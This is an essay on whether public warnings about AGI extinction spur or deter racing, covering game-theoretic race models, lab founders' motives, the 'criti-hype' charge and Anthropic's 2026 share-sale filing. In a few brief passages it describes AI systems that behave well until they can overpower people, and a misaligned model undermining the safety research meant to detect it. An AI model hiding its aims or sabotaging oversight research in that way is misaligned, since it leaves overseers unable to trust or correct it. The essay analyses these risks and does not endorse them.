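Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have also found that shared danger can support restraint. Tan reports that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, found that cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise thinks that adding shared existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Tan attributes the difference between Abraham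 and colleagues' result and the suicide region to timing, because they model countries that have not yet started to race. If so, an early warning is more likely to deter people than a late one, because later listeners are more likely to assume that somebody will build AGI regardless.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other as they improve a technology. Every improvement raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Either firm can stop permanently and keep earning from what it has already built. A firm does better to stop once the percentage increase in profit from going further no longer makes up for the added risk of losing everything. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes past a definite point, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and prefer to stop too.

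A more dangerous technology brings that point forward. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with the values they plot, doubling the initial risk halves how far the firms can go. Doubling every level of profit changes nothing, because a disaster would destroy the larger profits too. This is almost the reverse of Tan's result. Firms slow down when they learn of the danger, but learning the size of the prize has no effect unless they also come to believe that profits will rise more steeply as the technology improves.

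The result is weaker if news travels slowly. A firm that stops falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps racing, and if the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster. Distrust has a similar effect. In the version of the model that Fudenberg and Koh use to study trust, disaster is certain if each firm thinks the other is quite likely to be a fanatic who would never stop. With moderate trust, the firms might stop at once or might race until disaster. Better monitoring can even do harm in the middle range, because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

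Fudenberg and Koh begin with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but called an enforceable agreement "very hard". Both men already knew about the danger, but evidence that their rivals believed in it too might help. Public warnings from the heads of competing companies could provide some of that evidence if the companies' conduct made the warnings credible.

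### How much safety rivals give up

A warning can also change how carefully people race once they have decided to do so. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that are all trying to build the first AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which represents its precautions and equals the probability that its AI works safely. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. When μ is low, cutting corners matters more than skill.

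Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. It also makes disaster more likely, but only if that team wins, which has a probability of 1/n with n teams. The two effects balance when the safety level is μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

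Because success always counts as 1 and disaster as 0, raising all the stakes in proportion does not change how careful the teams are. Their caution depends on how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. In the symbols used earlier, this enmity is (V + L)/(V + D), or about 0.18 when V and L are 100 and D is 1,000. With two teams and μ at 0.2, the chance of disaster is then 45%. Doubling V and L raises it to 70%. Doubling D instead makes the teams take every precaution, and doubling all three leaves the chance at 45%. So a warning makes racers more reckless if it emphasises the prize and more careful if it emphasises the disaster, even if it persuades no one to drop out.

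A warning also does harm if it attracts new competitors. With five teams instead of two, the 45% chance becomes 78%. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a related result for firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. One more company founded by someone who saw an opportunity in a warning could therefore matter a good deal, even if every existing company became slightly more cautious.

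Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about the competition can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 2, neither team cuts corners if they know neither their own capability nor their rival's. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both, because the leader can then see how close the other team is. Warnings that name the companies or countries closest to AGI in order to sound urgent may therefore add to the danger.

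### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman and *Against racing to AGI* both argue that the assumptions behind a race also make it a bad idea. In the model, a bid for dominance would add to C by provoking attacks and raise p by requiring haste. In the second row of the table of warnings, racing gained 65. A 10% chance of a war in which the listener lost 700 would cancel that gain, and so would a rise in p and r from 10% to just over 20%.

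Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, but they also give an example in which a state still builds. The United States is on the verge of superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't, and it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as human extinction. It therefore accepts a 10% chance of the worst outcome to avoid a 20% chance. The example includes no prize for winning, so the state builds only out of fear of its rival, and the result depends on making L as large as D. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

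Katzke and Futerman propose lowering q, the chance that China builds. They expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres that other countries could easily see, and point out that a state can hold back without being certain its rival will do the same. In their example, q would have to fall from 20% to below 10%.

*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, starts with the usual view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma and changes the payoffs in stages. At first, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is then better whatever the rival does. The risks of a race lower the value of racing together from 2 to 1, but racing is still better either way. Doubts about whether the winner could dominate lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. Finally, the benefits of cooperation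 raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which makes the game a stag hunt. With these final payoffs, a country should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of these numbers matters. In their tables, a smaller prize and the benefits of cooperation end the dilemma, but the danger of catastrophe does not. One reason the danger does not is that they subtract it only when both countries race, although a country racing alone could also lose control of its AGI. Subtracting it there too would strengthen their case and give warnings about loss of control more influence on the decision.

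They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, which is the case Tan models. They consider that case unrealistic because a country that races convinces others that they must race too. A government can therefore easily overestimate q. It may look at a rival's growing programme and put the chance that the rival will build AGI at 90%, when much of that programme is a response to the government's own. If holding back would cut the chance to 50%, the highest acceptable risk in the first table is 20% instead of 59%.

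A sceptic can reply that a race that is bad for a country's citizens may still tempt its rulers. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive, but rulers may also want to dominate, and they can enjoy the power while taxpayers meet most of the cost. Suppose D is 1,000 for everyone and q is 0.5. Citizens who would gain 20 from their country's victory, lose 50 from its defeat and pay 20 for the race should refuse to race if the chance of disaster is above 5%. Rulers who would gain or lose 300 and pay only 5 should accept a chance of up to 47%. At a 10% chance of disaster, these rulers would race even if they were certain that the other side would not, so they again face a prisoner's dilemma.

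Katzke and Futerman's warning that superintelligence would concentrate power in a few hands has the same weakness. That concentration would harm citizens, but the few people who expect to hold the power would count it as part of V. So two countries could fail to agree on a treaty that both populations would welcome, because both governments would rather race.

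## How a listener can keep the claim about power and drop the claim about danger

People who warn about AGI claim at least that it would be extremely powerful and that it would endanger everyone, including whoever builds it. Partial uptake occurs when a listener accepts only part of this message. The listener may reject the claim about danger, but they may also stop listening before the speaker reaches it, forget it, or take it to mean something milder, such as that the wrong people might get AGI first. In the model above, partial uptake makes racing attractive to a listener who once saw AGI as a modest product, because the stakes rise a hundredfold while the estimated chance of losing control stays at 10%.

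### The friend who stops halfway

In Karnofsky's story on Cold Takes, a friend grasps AI's power but misses the danger. The persuader naturally starts with the power, which is enough to make the friend act before the persuader has conveyed the danger. In this way, an honest persuader with a sound case can lead someone to join the race.

Karnofsky calls the friend's outlook the "competition" frame. People who adopt it mainly ask who will make the important decisions when AI transforms the world. They may try to make sure that AI arrives first in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up companies whose leaders seem wise. In the "caution" frame, the main worry is that a furious race will leave everyone worse off, either because AI systems with dangerous goals defeat humanity or because people rush to seize resources and make their own values permanent. People in this frame want to build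 trust between the major powers and discourage governments and investors from pouring money into AI. The two frames often lead to opposite actions, most clearly on whether to hurry.

Karnofsky sees merit in both frames and admits that the division is a simplification. He fears that the competition frame will win by default, partly because it is easier to understand. That is plausible, since people know what a race is and most already have a side. But this is his impression, and he does not test it.

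### Why belief in the power may last longer

People can check the claim about power for themselves by seeing whether each new AI product does more than the last. The danger is harder to check, because a system that behaves well today may not behave well once it can overpower people. Karnofsky compares the problem to drug-testing the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean because he hid his doping unusually well. He also compares it to the problem faced by King Lear, whose daughters' behaviour while he ruled did not show him how they would treat him after he gave up power.

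Some testimony suggests that visible results persuade people. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google's AI company DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures researchers used to test their systems, was very influential in attracting investment to AI. He also said that DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo changed some people's minds. Neither was a warning, so belief in the power of AI can evidently spread without one.

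The claim about power also flatters able people. An engineer may feel needed on hearing that the builders of AGI will shape the future, but the claim that nobody can build it safely implies that the engineer's talents are a hazard. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that some of OpenAI's early recruiting appealed to this wish to be needed. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Elon Musk told the new staff that their rivals outgunned them "by a ridiculous margin" but that "we have right on our side". Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make the recruits huge counter-offers, and he reported that the recruits were joking that DeepMind unfortunately couldn't offer "do the right thing". He also proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, so it is hard to know how much the sense of mission mattered.

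Another reason is that the listener can act on the competition frame. An investor or engineer can start a company next month but can't negotiate a treaty between the United States and China. This is an argument from common sense, and its strongest support here is the founding of OpenAI.

Finally, people tend to overrate their ability to control things. Psychologists have demonstrated this "illusion of control" in games of chance, where people act as though their choices could influence a random result. Applying the finding to AI is conjecture, because engineers do have some control over what they build. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was certainly overconfident in July 2017, when he promised in an email to "completely solve" adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool an AI system, by the end of August. Researchers were still working on the problem years later. But in the same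 email he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, so he was too optimistic about progress in general, not only about control.

### The "valley of doom"

Futerman, who wrote *The Manhattan Trap* with Katzke, applies a similar idea to governments. He argues that as the US government becomes more "awake" to AGI, the danger first rises and then falls. By "awake" he means that officials know superintelligence is possible, give it high priority, recognize that it might bring a decisive strategic advantage, and see some existential threat in it. He expects moderate danger when officials are barely awake, the worst outcomes when their awareness is fairly high, and the least danger when they are fully awake. He calls the worst range the "AGI awakeness valley of doom".

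A government that is barely aware of AGI may still slow AI down for ordinary reasons. Voters worry about their jobs, deepfakes and their children's safety, and politicians respond with rules that also delay more powerful systems. Societies have slowed other technologies, such as genetically modified crops in Europe, without believing those technologies could end the world.

Futerman expects national-security thinking to override these domestic worries once officials learn that AGI might let one country dominate all others. Officials then see China as the existential threat, and racing as the obvious response. His example is Aschenbrenner, who acknowledges the existential risk from AI but still recommends extreme acceleration to stay ahead. A government leaves the valley when it understands that the AI itself threatens its country, whoever builds it. Drastic measures such as a treaty with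 China then become politically possible.

National-security reasoning might also persuade a government that believes AGI is powerful but not dangerous to hold back, as *The Manhattan Trap* was meant to show. Futerman considers this route fragile because officials could easily go back to racing if they suspected that China had a hidden data centre or thought their own data centres were safe from attack.

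Futerman bases the valley on judgement, not measurements, and he admits that "awakeness" is a confused concept because it reduces several beliefs to one scale. This matters because two governments could be equally awake yet probably behave very differently, if one had learned mostly about the prize and the other mostly about losing control. The valley exists only if governments tend to learn about the prize first, as Karnofsky says the friend did. If they do, telling officials a little may be worse than telling them nothing. Whether to wake them at all then depends, as Futerman says, on the odds of getting them all the way across the valley and on whether a sleepy government would be safe enough.

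Legg had a similar fear in 2011, when he was already running a company that was trying to build AGI. An interviewer asked whether people were aware enough of the risks from AI, and he answered that awareness was too low but could be "a double edged sword". He said that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

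Futerman's argument also assumes that leaders who fully understand the danger will hold back. The founders of the leading AI companies are a partial test of this, because several of them had studied the warnings long before most politicians had heard of AGI.

### DeepMind

Legg came to believe in AGI without needing a warning. He told Patel that he formed his expectations around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The book convinced him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, and he reasoned that anyone who found algorithms able to use them would benefit.

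Legg was also in touch with Yudkowsky's circle early on. The philosopher and historian Émile Torres, in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), writes that Legg contributed to SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky created in 2001. Its advertised topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the hypothetical moment when AI begins to redesign itself and rapidly becomes superintelligent. So at least some of what Legg could have picked up there was encouragement to build such an AI.

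By 2009 Legg was arguing with the warning. As he understood it, Yudkowsky's research institute thought AGI so dangerous that only a single, centrally coordinated effort to produce a provably correct design could be safe. Legg replied that relying on one highly constrained effort "spells almost certain failure". He preferred an organisation that would back several promising teams, drop those that stalled, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, the organisation would shift its focus to making that team's design as safe as possible.

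Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The next year he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and guessed that badly built human-level AI had a "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" chance of leading to human extinction within about a year. He told TIME that he would talk explicitly about how soon AGI might arrive and how risky it could be, to see how comfortable people were with ideas that many found "completely bonkers". People could pass that test by taking AGI seriously, whether or not they were worried about it.

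People who warned about AGI helped DeepMind raise money too. 1843's *DeepMind and Google* reports that Hassabis wanted a minute with the billionaire Peter Thiel and spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit, a conference that Thiel funded and Yudkowsky had co-founded. According to Torres, Thiel then invested $1.85 million. But Hassabis needed access to Thiel, which he could have got at a conference where nobody mentioned extinction.

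DeepMind's founders kept the danger in mind once they had money. NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* reported that when Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed to create a board to review the safety and ethics of AI. But safety research was slow to start. Legg recalls that DeepMind hired its first safety researcher around 2013, and that he agreed to work on safety only part-time because giving up other AI research might have damaged his career. Legg thinks DeepMind has probably sped up AI's capabilities "a bit", but he finds it hard to judge what would have happened without it, since other researchers often have the same ideas at about the same time.

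Hassabis still gives warnings while running one of the leading laboratories. At a 2026 event, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among AI companies and called for regulation that could keep pace (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

### OpenAI

In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and explained that a machine need not be evil to kill everyone, because almost any goal might lead it to use resources that people need. He called on governments to regulate the technology, though he doubted his proposed safeguards would prevent anything except accidental errors. He thanked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky, among others, for reading drafts.

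Three months later Altman emailed Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". In the earlier model's terms, Altman was treating q, the chance that a rival builds AGI, as close to 1, where the size of the disaster no longer affects the decision.

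By June 2015 Altman was proposing to create "the first general AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement". He and Musk had also discussed a public letter about regulation. Altman suggested holding the letter until the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed with the whole plan. They could build a laboratory themselves, and they put that ahead of asking governments to act.

OpenAI's founders described their purpose as spreading the power of AI widely. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that AI should be freely available to everyone and "not a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human", in a remark that Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes. In January 2016 a critic wrote to Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work might make the world less safe. The critic linked to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, which is also available as the Future of Life Institute's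 *Should AI Be Open?*

Alexander complained that people on both sides kept discussing who would "use" a superintelligence, as if it were a microwave. If a villain managed to use one, he wrote, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because any usable control over the first superintelligence was more than humanity had a right to expect.

Musk forwarded the critic's message to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied within an hour. He took the essay to be about sudden progress. If safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. He suggested that OpenAI become less open as AGI approached. This was a reasonable response to part of the criticism, but it treated a warning about everyone's AI as a warning about other people's, and he did not discuss whether OpenAI could control its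 own AGI.

OpenAI's founders often wrote about rivals in their private emails. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, but they thought the control Musk was demanding over OpenAI could make him a dictator instead. They also admitted that they had not seriously considered what success would mean, "because it seemed so hubristic". The dispute over dictatorship was about who would control AGI, since a human dictator would need an AGI that obeys.

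Safety could also be part of the stated goal but missing from the plan to reach it. In July 2017 Sutskever set out what OpenAI had to do "to be in the business of building safe AGI". He said it needed the best results every year, 5,000 specialised processors instead of 600, a staff of 200 within three years, and an overwhelming hardware advantage. He did not list safety research among the requirements.

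However, the founders kept their fear of losing control. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," Brockman wrote in January 2018. He wanted more work on controlling AGI and said OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. In the same email, he called for custom chips, a huge data centre and 900 staff by the end of 2020. He also thought OpenAI was the only organisation on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years.

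### Anthropic and xAI

Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, so they knew OpenAI's reasoning at first hand. Legg says he has known Amodei since about 2005 and they talked on and off about AGI safety. Salon quotes Amodei telling the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he could see no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity, and that people should take this seriously "at the very least as a tail risk". His remarks show that he believed in the danger, but they are weaker evidence of why he started Anthropic than OpenAI's emails are of Altman's motives, because he made them in public.

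Some employees say this belief is sincere and widespread. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. In a post that appears in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. He added that executives often soften their language in the press. Neel Nanda, a researcher at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

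Musk twice went from fearing AI to founding a company to build it. He first co-founded OpenAI to compete with Google. Then, in March 2023, he signed the open letter calling for a pause, and four months later he announced a new AI company, xAI. Earlier that year, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had pleaded on his blog, thezvi, for Musk not to respond to his fear by founding another company. This time Musk also complained that OpenAI's chatbot was "too woke", so fear of extinction was not his only motive.

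### Founders who accepted both claims

Unlike Karnofsky's friend, most of these founders believed both that AGI would be powerful and that it could kill everyone. Altman also believed that somebody would build it regardless and that he could assemble a more responsible group than Google. Torres gives a similar explanation of why people who fear AGI build it. To a founder who thinks this way, a reckless rival strengthens the motive to race, so the danger itself can seem like a reason to start a company.

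This failure differs from partial uptake and needs a different remedy. Altman had already written his own explanation of the danger, so another would not have helped. He might have changed his mind given evidence that Google would hold back if others did, or that OpenAI was no more likely than Google to keep control. Yudkowsky and Soares say they told Altman and Musk that starting OpenAI seemed foolish, but Google was still in the race.

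The founders lost part of the message in another way, by replacing the call to slow down with a plan to build AGI carefully. Having to keep up with rivals then left them less freedom to be careful. When they discussed AGI among themselves, they often described the danger as Hassabis, or Musk, controlling it. Someone who accepts the whole warning can therefore still act much like a person who heard only the claim about power.

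People who knew a great deal about the danger raced anyway, which is awkward for Futerman's argument but does not refute it. He was writing about governments, which can sign treaties, inspect data centres and restrain companies at home. Altman could do none of these things in 2015. A fully awake government would have more ways to stop its rivals, and so less reason to assume that they were unstoppable. But to get out of the valley, it would have to both understand the danger and believe that restraint could work.

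### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

The most quoted evidence that warnings attract builders is a Twitter post from 3 February 2023, in which Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the field in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced the post and presented it as a counter-attack, since Yudkowsky had recently blamed Altman and his peers for humanity's coming doom.

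Altman had a reason to tease Yudkowsky, the best-known critic of AGI. Saying that Yudkowsky had done the most to bring AGI about was a way to return the accusation, and Altman added a joke about the Nobel Peace Prize. Torres thinks Altman was partly trolling but basically right, and argues that without people like Yudkowsky there would probably be no AGI race.

Altman is a good witness to what first interested him in AGI, though he was looking back after many years. The story of Thiel and the summit supports his claim about DeepMind's funding, but the help was an introduction to an investor. His claim about OpenAI is harder to confirm. In the emails of May and June 2015, he gave Google as the reason to act and did not mention Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's ideas may still have reached him indirectly, for example through Bostrom's book. Torres also counts conferences, mailing lists and investments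 by worried people as evidence that such people drove the race. All of these may have helped start it, but they don't show that hearing a warning made anyone want to build AGI.

Private emails from the time are better evidence than a joke eight years later, but their writers also had something to gain. Altman was trying to recruit Musk in 2015, and presenting Google as the threat was a good way to interest him. Founders may also leave less flattering motives out of their public explanations. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an October 2022 email from Altman to OpenAI's board, which came out in Musk's lawsuit. Altman wrote that one of OpenAI's policies had the advantage of helping to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and making it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Someone worried about a race might want fewer competitors for safety reasons, but any ambitious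 company would also want fewer competitors.

The founders are also unrepresentative listeners, because they are known for having built something. Many other people read *Superintelligence* or Yudkowsky's essays, and some of them went into safety research or decided to stay away from AI. These people founded no companies, so there were no founding emails for a court to publish. A fair estimate of how often warnings lead people to build AI would have to include them.

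## Investors and the charge that extinction warnings are a sales pitch

Many critics think extinction warnings help AI companies raise money. They argue that a product that could end civilization must be extremely powerful, and investors pay for powerful products, so a company that warns about its product also advertises it. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that a technology able to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot!" He said a few entrepreneurs had used this idea to interest investors, but he named none.

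### Criti-hype

Warnings that serve as a sales pitch are usually called "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel (2021) coined in *You're Doing It Wrong* for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, was mainly complaining about outsiders, such as academics and journalists who believed companies' inflated claims and turned them into warnings. Later writers applied the word to the companies themselves. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, accuses the companies of salesmanship and describes criti-hype as "hyperbolic self-criticism" that promotes the power of technology.

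The charge became popular again in the autumn of 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with his warning. Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx wrote in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue AI generate press and "impress potential investors", and that the companies' environmental damage is the greater threat.

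Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, also considers customers. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, reasons that the huge sums invested in AI will pay off only if people use it in every part of their lives, which they will do only if they think it is very good. He jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilization "can surely handle some work emails".

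The charge combines a claim about motive, that companies issue warnings in order to sell; a claim about effect, that warnings bring in money whatever anyone intended; and a claim about truth, that the danger must be invented because talking about it pays. Any of these could be right even if the others are wrong.

### Motive

Several critics do not assume a cynical motive. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks technology leaders have promoted a myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it. Coxon had written that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio replies that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", and considers such warnings part of the sales effort, "intentional or not".

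The timing of Coxon's and Hubinger's statements also makes a stunt less likely. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) points out that Anthropic was about to publish the prospectus for its first public share sale, at a valuation that bankers thought might reach $2 trillion. Companies and their banks try to control publicity before a sale, so they are very unlikely to have arranged for the head of alignment science to announce that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Financial journalists also saw the statements as a problem for the sale. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and included a spoof list of risks for the prospectus.

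The charge better fits a warning that Anthropic itself published in June 2026, while it was preparing to sell shares. *When AI builds itself* described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. It said this could do enormous good in science and healthcare but might also increase the risk of people losing control. Fortune (2026) reported that the post also said Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. An analyst in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* called the post potentially scary "because it's also great marketing". But Anthropic also used it to urge an industry-wide pause, an odd request from a company that only wants to sell more AI. The productivity figures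 would also have attracted business customers without the warning.

Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs, a different message from extinction warnings. This suggests that AI companies prefer to present AI as helpful when selling to the public, though the commercials may not show how they talk to investors.

Warnings may also help a company hire. According to State of AI, Coxon joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety, which years of warnings had helped build. If so, the warnings helped Anthropic recruit a capable researcher, who later left because he took the danger seriously.

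### Truth

In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the claim about truth by arguing that whether a danger is real doesn't depend on whether talking about it is profitable. Whether executives can raise money this way is relevant to how far to trust them, but finding out whether superintelligence would kill people requires studying how such a system would behave.

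If AI executives would warn of extinction whether or not they believed it, their warnings are no evidence of danger. People who rely on the companies' testimony would have to judge the arguments themselves or turn to people with nothing to sell.

Seymour does offer an argument about the technology, which is that a language model has no goals of its own. Researchers may find it useful to describe a model as wanting something, but he thinks this "goal" is only a regularity in the model's behaviour and cannot cause new goals such as self-preservation. Whether he is right does not depend on who profits from the warnings. If he is right and the warnings do attract money, investors are paying for a power that the technology may never have.

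Yudkowsky and Soares also say that AI companies usually play the danger down. They cite Sam Altman, who warned about extinction in 2015 but did not repeat the warning when he addressed Congress in 2023, listing concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity instead. Altman evidently did not think extinction was a useful subject for every audience, but he was speaking to people who could regulate his company, so the omission does not show what he thought would appeal to investors.

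### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 as part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned in the prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. Anthropic also said that autonomous systems might act harmfully on a large scale without human intervention. Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the research meant to detect it. Anthropic also warned in the filing that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry,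 might be able to cover a catastrophic accident.

These passages are legal disclosures, not advertising. US law requires a company to tell buyers about the important risks of owning its shares. If the filing is misleading or leaves out something important, investors can sue the company, its directors and the banks selling the shares. Lawyers therefore list almost everything that could go wrong, since it is harder for investors to complain later about a risk the company disclosed. In a promotion, the company can choose whether to mention a danger, when and to whom.

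The length of Anthropic's risk section, about 94 of 300 pages, is also weak evidence of alarm. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in it, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400. Much of the section covers ordinary business matters, such as computing contracts that require payment even if customers leave.

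State of AI had predicted that Anthropic's lawyers would replace extinction with milder risks in the S-1, such as lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation. The word "existential" did appear, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, went through the filing closely and found only brief, impersonal mentions of existential risk. In his view, the company played down the danger and tried to sound as normal as it could while still claiming a grand mission. If Anthropic's bankers had thought extinction warnings would attract investors, they would probably have wanted more of them in the filing. But fear of lawsuits could also explain why the mentions were so brief.

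Anthropic's plan for growth comes closer to what the critics describe. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop". In his summary, it intends to achieve recursive self-improvement and expects to lose to its rivals if it does not. Anthropic had said in June that this process might increase the risk of losing control. An investor would therefore see the same ability presented as both the source of future profits and a possible cause of catastrophe. Mills adds that the company admits its models may improve "more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. That sentence is a legal warning, but a reader interested only in growth could take it as good news about how fast the models may improve.

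Some investors may regard Anthropic's commitment to safety as a drawback. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to "discount the stock". Analysts at the market-data company PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 before the filing, but thought the details might move it to between 5.5 and 8.5. They wanted to know, among other things, how much control the founders would have. These judgments concern the company's structure and do not show how investors respond to talk of extinction.

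### Why a shareholder may ignore extinction

The danger of extinction gives small investors little financial reason to avoid shares in an AI company. If they refuse to buy, somebody else will, and their refusal will not make extinction less likely. If everyone dies, the money they kept in the bank will be useless too. They are in much the same position as the listener in the earlier model of a race, who was certain that a rival would build AGI anyway and so no longer had reason to consider the size of the disaster.

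Suppose a share will be worth 100 if a company succeeds in building AGI and nothing if it fails. An investor who puts the chance of success at 10% should value the share at 10. A warning then convinces this investor that success is 20% likely and that AGI would have a 10% chance of killing everyone. Even if the share is counted as worthless when everyone dies, its value rises to 18. An investor who already put the chance of success at 20% learns only about the danger and should lower the valuation from 20 to 18. A warning can therefore help sell shares only to people who had underestimated the technology. By the autumn of 2026, after years of publicity, there were fewer such people.

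A warning can also reduce profits by persuading governments or companies to slow down. If the first investor thinks there is a 50% chance that the warning will stop the project, the share is worth 9, slightly less than before the warning. The warning lowers the share's value whenever that chance is above 44%. So the shareholder has much more reason to worry about regulation than about extinction.

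### Share prices in September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development on Saturday 12 September 2026, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. When American markets reopened on Monday, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell 3.36% and lost $176.6 billion in market value, according to *"AI减速论"砸向芯片股* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines chip factories need, fell 7.25%.

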